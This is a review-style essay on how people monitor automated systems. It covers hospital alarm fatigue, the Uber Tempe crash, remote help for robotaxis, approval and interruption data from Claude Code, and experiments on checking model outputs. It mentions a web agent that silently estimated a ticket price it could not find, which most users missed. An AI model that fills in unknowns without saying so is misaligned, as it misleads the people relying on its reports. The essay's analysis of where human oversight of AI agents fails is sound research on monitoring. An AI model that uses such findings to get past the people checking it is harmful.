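The extra channel brought no measurable benefit. Death or a sign of serious harm, such as a seizure or very acidic blood, occurred in 0.9% of babies with the ST analysis and 0.7% of those without. Chance could explain that difference, but the 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction in relative risk of more than 13%. Caesarean rates were similar, at 16.9% and 16.2%. The same research network also found no benefit in a large trial of a fetal oximeter, although American regulators had approved both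 devices based on smaller trials.

These results are a reason not to assume that a diverse channel will resolve ambiguity. In theory, ST analysis was a good candidate because it measured something different and staff were meant to use it when the first channel left them unsure. The trial's main results do not show whether the signal was uninformative or staff used it poorly.

### Why detecting more may not prevent harm

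Some harms are too rare for a trial to measure. In the large oximeter trial, anaesthesia may have caused seven deaths, three with oximeters and four without, or about one in 3,000 patients. If oximeters prevented half of such deaths, a trial would need about 280,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* notes that none of the existing trials was large enough to detect an effect on deaths around the time of surgery. The Danish results are good evidence that oximeters do not greatly reduce ordinary complications, but they provide only weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

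Many of the problems a sensitive monitor detects would have done no damage. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory probably makes no difference to the outcome. The trials also took place in Denmark and the United States, where standards of anaesthesia are high. Oximeters may prevent more harm in hospitals with fewer other safeguards.

An added monitor can have a real benefit that doesn't show up in the overall results. In another of the five trials, Ochroch and colleagues (2006) studied 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery. Eight of the 589 patients with continuous oximetry returned to intensive care because of lung problems, compared with 27 of the 630 others. But more of the continuously monitored patients returned for other reasons (32, compared with 26), and the difference in total transfers was not statistically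 significant. Continuous monitoring may have made nurses more watchful in general. It is unclear whether the additional transfers helped those patients or were unnecessary.

An alert can also fail because it doesn't change what anyone does. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a learned system checked hospital patients' ECGs for signs of weak heart function. The natural next step is an ultrasound scan of the heart, but 17.1% of patients in the alert group had one, against 17.3% in the control group. Deaths were also about equal, at 4.3% and 4.5%, which is unsurprising given that the alert group had no more scans.

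*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from continuous monitoring but could not establish how much it mattered. Nurses on surgical wards usually check vital signs every few hours. In an earlier study that the paper cites, checks every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen stayed low for a full hour. In the 2026 trial, patients on two wards wore wrist monitors. Every four weeks, the wards switched between hiding the readings and showing them, with alerts sent to the nurses' phones.

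Among the 798 patients analyzed, the median time with low oxygen over 48 hours was 71 minutes when nurses could see the readings and 104 minutes when they could not. Low blood pressure and rapid heartbeat did not decrease significantly. Four patients died in the group with visible readings and seven in the group with hidden readings, while 21 and 31, respectively, went to intensive care. Those differences are encouraging but could easily be chance, and Khanna and colleagues say the trial had less than a tenth of the statistical power it needed to assess such outcomes. They also doubt whether half an hour less of low oxygen over two days matters to patients.

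### Alerts that improved outcomes

The best result for an added monitor comes from a learned system in Taiwan that analysed ECGs and alerted doctors to high-risk patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such trials, reports that among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died with the alerts and 4.3% without. Among the high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease with the alerts and 2.4% without, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*.

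Another Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, tested a similar system for detecting a type of heart attack that requires a prompt procedure to reopen a blocked artery. For patients in the emergency department, the median time from arrival to that procedure fell from 96 to 82 minutes. Here the alert led directly to a known treatment and addressed the delay in starting it.

Both systems read ECGs that hospitals already record, so neither required a new sensor. The information was already available, and the alerts helped doctors with the other two preconditions for monitoring, noticing the information and interpreting it. A company with long traces from its AI agents may likewise gain more from analyzing those traces better than from recording more data.

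The evidence on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is less clear. Sepsis alerts also draw on data that hospitals already have, and antibiotics are urgent. In one trial with 598 emergency patients, an automatic warning that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients then spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. But *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 patients and found no significant effect on deaths. This may be because patients received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average.

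SCREEN, a much larger trial that came too late for that analysis, covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. An alert appeared in a patient's record when the patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Wards switched to visible alerts in a randomized order, and the same software ran silently on wards that had not yet switched.

Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After statistical adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death. Adjustment was necessary because later periods had more wards with alerts and the COVID-19 pandemic was under way. In the alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% in the other group. Since the benefit appears only after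 adjustment, it depends on whether the statistical model handled the pandemic correctly. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for never discussing the small unadjusted difference.

The SCREEN alerts also changed treatment. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was silent. Patients on wards with visible alerts were also 14% less likely to need drugs to raise their blood pressure, though again only after adjustment. However, even after adjustment, more of them started dialysis or similar kidney treatment (4.5% against 3.6%) and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Extra treatment may have caused some of these cases, so the alerts may have harmed some patients even if they saved lives overall.

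Study design affects how well monitors appear to work. *The effect of early warning scoring systems on adverse outcome* reviews eight studies of scores that combine several vital signs to flag surgical patients who are getting worse. Three found significantly fewer deaths, but none of those three was randomised, so other improvements in care could explain the drop. Neither of the two randomised studies found a significant reduction. More trials of learned monitors are coming. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) gives the plan for a randomised trial in several hospitals of an AI system that predicts cardiac arrests on general wards.

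### Alarm counts in intensive care

Trials of this kind usually add one monitor at a time, but an intensive-care patient may already have a dozen channels, each with its own alarm limits. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients.

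The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, comparing seven ECG signals with other evidence, such as blood pressure. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, though the alarms varied greatly in reliability.

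| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (no effective heartbeat) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast abnormal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow abnormal rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

Even a true alarm often required no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself, 168 of the ventricular tachycardia alarms were real. Only 12 of these episodes, in six patients, lasted the 30 seconds that would justify treatment under the guidelines, and all 12 were life-threatening. Nurses had to find roughly one urgent case in every 300 alarms of this type.

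Staff who hear many false or unimportant alarms may stop responding to them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 that followed several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Nurses sometimes ignore alarms or switch them off inappropriately, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal.

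The same problem is more concentrated in industrial plants, where one disturbance can push many readings past their limits at once. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes because they made the operators' response less effective. The screens also provided no overview of the process, and the control system indicated that a valve was open when it was shut. Staff kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down. The accident at Three Mile Island 15 years earlier also involved an alarm flood and a wrong valve indication.

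### Reducing the alarm load

The San Francisco hospital already ranked its alarms. The most dangerous rhythms set off continuous beeping, less urgent problems one or two beeps, and minor ones only a text message. This made 85% of the alarms silent, yet 187 a day per bed still sounded. For ranking to work, staff also have to adjust the alarm limits for each patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a pulse of 130 to 135, just above the standard limit of 130, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 and silencing the repeated rhythm alarm would have stopped most of them.

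Another remedy is to delay the alarm and sound it only if the problem persists. Of the 168 real ventricular tachycardia alarms, 143 lasted less than ten seconds. A ten-second delay would have silenced those and still alerted staff to all 12 life-threatening episodes, though ten seconds later. Delay would work even better for ST-segment alarms, which warn of a poor blood supply to the heart. The usual medical criterion is a shift of at least 1 millimetre on the trace for at least a minute. The hospital's monitors sounded at 2 millimetres with no delay, and 91% of the alarms ended within a minute. These settings produced many useless alarms and would have missed a lasting shift of 1.5 millimetres. A lower limit with a one-minute delay would match the criterion better.

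Hospitals can also remove an alarm. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment, and none of its 4,361 alarms coincided with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. This is a good reason to remove the alarm, but the data came from only 99 patients, so there could still be rare exceptions.

Drew and colleagues also recommend that monitors use all their channels before sounding an alarm. One patient caused 45% of the rhythm alarms they examined. The patient's heartbeat was faint in six of the seven ECG signals, so the monitor missed beats and reported pauses, although the seventh signal was strong enough to count the beats. In other cases, movement such as brushing teeth looked like a deadly rhythm in six signals while the seventh, which the bedside screen often did not display, showed a normal heartbeat. Extra channels can therefore reduce false alarms if software compares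 them, but they add to the alarm load if each one has its own alarm.

Drew and colleagues proposed these changes but did not test them. Their records also can't show how many emergencies a quieter system would miss, because the team checked the alarms that occurred and did not search for dangerous rhythms that set off no alarm. A hospital that reports only a drop in alarms leaves the same question open, since the missing alarms could include some for real emergencies.

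The wrist-monitor trial comes closer to measuring the harm from fewer alarms. When Khanna and colleagues hid the readings, they kept alerts for extreme values, such as oxygen below 80%, as a safeguard. The trial therefore partly compared a strict alarm criterion with a looser one, oxygen below 90%. With the strict criterion, patients spent about half an hour longer with low oxygen over two days. The hidden displays may account for some of that difference, and the trial was too small to determine whether the stricter criterion led to more deaths.

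## People supervising self-driving vehicles and software agents

People who supervise self-driving cars and software agents monitor systems that are at least partly learned, whereas nurses and anaesthetists monitor patients. Computers also log much of what the machine and the operator do. The fullest published record of both comes from a fatal crash.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system. The system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last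 seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system reported no sensor failures. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
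|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continues |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Car continues |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Car continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary, then moving along the next lane | Car continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | System plans to steer around it |
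| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | System holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alarm sounds, system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, but the software made poor use of the readings. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. Her positions alone would have shown something moving steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. More sensors of the same kind would have supplied data to the same faulty rules. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised her and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact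 (Fortune, 2019).

The operator had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement. The car logged the system's changing classifications, which investigators found afterwards. When the system recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over, but it gave no alert during that second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In signal detection terms, Uber had set a strict criterion, and as a result the alarm came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

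### Where the operator was looking

The operator's best source of information was the view through the windscreen. Investigators found that streetlights lit Herzberg's path and that nothing blocked the operator's view of her in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

An inward-facing camera showed that the operator looked down at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The operator's phone was there, and account records show that it was streaming a television programme. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The operator told investigators that the tablet had been the distraction,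 but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time.

The investigators called this a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator also deliberately broke the company's ban on phones, so it isn't a clear example of attention fading on its own. The breach was easy to get away with, since the operator had completed the route 73 times with the system in control and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

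An incident earlier in the trip shows how much the operator's response depended on the alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control within three seconds. The operator later missed a failure that the system did not announce, much as laboratory participants overlooked silent failures more often than false alarms.

### The second operator and the disabled warning

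Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving car. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then introduced a tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune.

The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Pairs in laboratory studies sometimes check less because each person relies on the other. However, those partners could not see each other's screens, whereas a passenger would probably have noticed the television programme. That may matter more than having a second person watch the road.

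The inward-facing camera could also have exposed the problem, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Afterwards, Uber returned to using two operators per vehicle and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

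The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which gave it a second safety channel from a different manufacturer. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

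Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no action by the driver, the simulated car missed her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, reproduced the scene with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

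Most of that benefit comes from the extra channel's ability to brake without the operator. When the warning would have sounded, the car was about 48 metres from Herzberg. At the braking rate police measured on that road, it needed about 22 metres to stop. A distracted operator would therefore have had about 1.3 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake.

### Remote help for robotaxis

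Robotaxi companies have since moved the person out of the car. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its remote staff as advisers. When a car cannot resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends them a request. A remote worker looks at live camera views and a reconstruction of the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion.

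This arrangement suits a car that has stopped and can wait. It offers less protection against a fault the car does not detect, because the car then sends no request. The system in Tempe detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to request help. At 71 km/h, a car travels about five metres during each quarter-second of delay in the video link.

Constant remote viewing would make a request unnecessary, but it depends on the camera. In the Tempe recordings, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. In a test at the same hour, a police officer driving the car reported seeing a stand-in pedestrian from 194 metres. The officer had the advantage of driving slowly and knowing where to look, but the NTSB's investigators also found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appeared in the video. Someone supervising through that camera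 would have lost most of the time available to a person in the driver's seat.

The number of cars per worker affects how long each car waits for help. If each car needs a minute of help every half hour, at random times, twenty cars would take up two-thirds of one worker's time, and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of one minute. Pooling workers shortens the wait as long as the requests are unrelated, but a common cause can leave many cars needing help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo said that a surge of requests from its cars created a backlog that added to congestion. Such a surge resembles an alarm flood, except that each unanswered request can leave a car stopped in the road.

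### How people supervise software agents

Software agents work in text, so their logs record every command and every human intervention. The largest body of data concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs programs. When Anthropic collected the data below, users had to approve each action by default. They could also let the agent run without approval, and they could interrupt it at any point.

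Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

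The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. These questions are useful, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask them, and a robotaxi's requests for help have the same weakness.

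Stanford researchers studied other uses of Claude by analysing roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic reports that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them and usually adapted the output instead of using it word for word. More than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. However, people read a draft in the course of editing it, while those supervising an agent have to decide how much to read.

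*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) argues that AI systems that investigate suspicious network activity produce written reasoning faster than any analyst can review it. It cites a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. It also describes a long-running study of one security team, whose analysts used language models to gather context but rarely to make the final decision.

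### Complacency or a better strategy

Anthropic interprets its Claude Code figures as users changing strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt more often, which counts against the idea that they stop paying attention.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate is weaker evidence that they catch more faults. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. New users can also block a bad action by refusing permission, which does not count as an interruption. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other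 users from the start.

Later data show that permission prompts achieve little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may have been safe. To test this, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

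Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a command chosen to be obviously dangerous. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with testers reading less carefully, but they could also have started requiring stronger evidence of danger before refusing. They had less to lose than people working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The result is still hard to dismiss, because about six in seven testers approved the command.

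If step-by-step approval catches so little, experienced users lose little by giving it up, and their choice looks reasonable. Nobody knows whether they catch more by watching, because nobody planted dangerous commands in their sessions. Refusing approval prevents an action, whereas an interruption usually comes after the action has begun. That is acceptable for an edit the user can reverse, but not for a deleted database.

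Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic classified 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude as irreversible. A system that required permission only for those would show people far fewer prompts, and each would deserve more attention. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their judgement when a request is infrequent and involves a real choice. But something has to identify the irreversible actions first, and any it misses would go ahead without a prompt.

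### Errors caught during X-ray experiments

Neither of these data sets records who noticed which fault. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records this for a team of one scientist and several AI agents. The team mapped films of nanoparticles with a powerful X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. A lead agent took instructions from the scientist and passed work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live plots.

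The experiments took more than 50 hours over three sessions. The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. A language model then searched the messages for corrected errors and identified who introduced each one, who first caught it and who reported the fix.

| Who first caught the error | Session 1 (87 errors) | Session 2 (162 errors) | Session 3 (143 errors) |
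|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| Lead agent | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| Specialist agents | 33% | 51% | 34% |

The scientist caught 17 errors in the first session and 14 in the second, while the total nearly doubled, so the scientist's low share in the second session does not reflect a collapse in attention. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the lead agent could hold less text in memory in that session, and the specialists corrected many of its statements about their own programs.

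The scientist and the agents also tended to catch different kinds of error. Agents found problems in code, logs and files, and noticed when the scientist gave the wrong data folder or a value that was off by a factor of ten. They caught 19 of the 21 errors the scientist introduced. The scientist more often noticed that results did not make physical sense, usually by looking at the plots. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. In another, the software had fitted orientations to data with no valid peaks.

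One error closely resembles the problem with the valve light at Three Mile Island, because a check confirmed the command but not its effect. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist saw on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in the program.

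The plot was a diverse channel, even though an agent drew it, because it used the positions the instrument had recorded. It is less clear how much of the scientist's contribution came from human judgement and how much from looking at plots. The analysis agent could also inspect images, and it once found a faint peak in a plot after its first program had missed the peak. Agents that routinely inspected the same plots might therefore have caught some of the errors the scientist found.

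The percentages are approximate. They come from one scientist at one instrument, and a model did the classifying. A human annotator checked samples of the reconstructed chains of corrections and decisions and confirmed 62% to 86% of them.

### Faults that nobody noticed

The X-ray table gives shares of the errors that somebody caught. The scientist's hit rate can't be calculated from it, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. If the team missed 10 errors in the first session, the scientist caught 18% of all the errors in that session. If the team missed 100, the scientist caught 9%.

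Uber's records have similar gaps. The company listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Like accident reports, the list omits encounters that ended safely, although operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The company also recorded camera checks only when they revealed an infraction. Without knowing how many checks found nothing, we can't estimate from the 18 offenders how common phone use was.

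Organisations can estimate the total number of faults, including those missed, by having two people inspect the same work separately. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the two people miss faults independently. If both tend to overlook the same ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. This method does not work on the X-ray messages, because once one participant had caught an error, the others could not find it independently.

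Another option is to review a random sample of the cases that were not flagged. Conklin and colleagues propose this for security work but have not tested it. Software would handle routine alerts alone, keep every record, and regularly send some to a person. Random samples work well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one.

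A further problem with records of AI use is that a model often classifies them. To protect privacy, the researchers who studied Claude conversations saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can cause the model to misclassify conversations, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The researchers first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. When Claude assesses how people supervise it, it may also miss faults in the records that it missed while working.

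Field records are also poor evidence of what would have happened with other instruments. Engineers can replay recorded data through a different system, as Volvo and Uber did after the Tempe crash, to see when a warning would have sounded or the brakes would have come on. But a replay can't show whether the operator would have looked up, or would have learned to ignore the warning after months of earlier ones, many of them false.

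## Experiments in which people check learned models

Field records leave out the errors that people miss, but experimenters can count these misses by planting errors in a model's output or picking cases where they know the model is wrong. Many of these experiments test whether people who see more of how a model reached its answer are better at telling when the answer is wrong.

### A model with visible workings

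*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple learned model, a formula that multiplies features such as floor area by fixed amounts and adds up the results. Some participants saw the formula and its numbers, while others saw a black box that showed only the predicted price. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from the presentation.

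The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. This worked for ordinary apartments but not for one that the researchers invented, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 67 square metres. People who saw the formula could work out why its price for this apartment was far too high. Yet their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw the black box. The researchers had expected the opposite. They repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels and got the same result.

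The simplest version of the formula helped people understand the model. When participants who saw a formula with two features guessed the model's predictions for ordinary apartments, they were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. Participants who saw a formula with eight features guessed worst, so more detail could make the model harder to predict than a black box.

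Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why the formula made mistakes harder to catch. The first is information overload, since the numbers may have drawn attention away from the apartment's odd layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. People who saw the formula guessed closer to the inflated price, so they started from a higher number. People who saw the black box guessed lower because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

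In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and half the participants got a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the formula did worse again, so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the results. With the message, both groups corrected the price more and the gap between them disappeared. The message contained no new facts about the apartment, whose layout was already on the screen, so it seems to have helped people notice what the formula had made them overlook.

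### When explanations help

Explanations have also had mixed results in studies of more complex models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reviewed experiments in which an AI system advised people and explained its advice. In all of them, people working with the system did worse than the system alone. The systems may have been too accurate for people to correct. If a person would get wrong every case that the system gets wrong, no explanation will help them overrule it at the right time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a later review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

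Those comparisons concern the whole team. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare advice that includes the explanation with the same advice alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes such experiments, in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, or made decisions worse when the AI was wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across such studies and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers measured success.

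Some explanations help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists identified lung lesions more precisely with an explainable system than with a black box. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments and offers a reason for the mixed results. All three types of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts. Explanations barely helped people judge whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, because they added little to what people already knew from reading the text.

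*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives another condition. As Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) summarise it in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, an explanation helps only when people can use it to verify the answer. For example, a radiologist can look at the scan to see whether there is a lesion. But the apartment experiments suggest that being able to verify an answer is not enough. Participants could have traced the inflated price to the bathrooms with simple arithmetic, but most had no reason to try until something drew their attention to the layout.

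### Confidence scores and source documents

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared explanations, confidence scores and source documents in one experiment. An AI system judged whether eight claims were true and gave each verdict a certainty percentage. The 208 participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and the third saw no explanation. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict.

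| Explanation | Accepted correct verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Documents opened by all means available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The last column gives the share of each group that opened all the documents. If we count rejecting a wrong verdict as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, d′ is about 1 in all three groups. The explanations therefore did not make people noticeably better at telling right from wrong verdicts, but they led people to open fewer documents and so partly replaced the evidence. That did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations drew on the same documents. Some participants also said they recognised errors when an explanation did not match its source.

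The certainty percentage affected people's decisions even though Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that wrong verdicts came with high certainty as often as correct ones did. People accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. In signal detection terms, the score shifted their criterion without adding evidence. A confidence score can help if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Some earlier studies found that showing uncertainty helped people identify unreliable advice.

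Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. Some evidence comes from an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. However, they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and the researchers had made sure the sources were good. The links may have helped mainly by showing that a reputable source existed, which would be less useful with a model that cites sources carelessly. In the 2026 experiment, where the documents opened in the same window, 64% of participants at least opened both documents for every claim.

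### Written reasoning

In a study of 50 people, Lim and colleagues compared six formats for presenting a language model's written reasoning, in which they had planted a single error. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding and locating errors in a plain sequence of steps. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and some people trusted them highly but were reluctant to check them. Choosing a format by user preference would therefore have made errors harder to find.

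In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, and those who trusted it more detected fewer errors. Participants were particularly bad at noticing missing steps, possibly because readers fill in such gaps themselves. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants found long reasoning repetitive and overwhelming, lost track of how its premises led to its conclusions, and had no way to verify individual steps.

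### Traces of a web-browsing agent

An agent's trace contains actions as well as reasoning, so it should give people more to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, the trace listed the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants gave the agent three tasks at once. Together, the participants and the agent made errors in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

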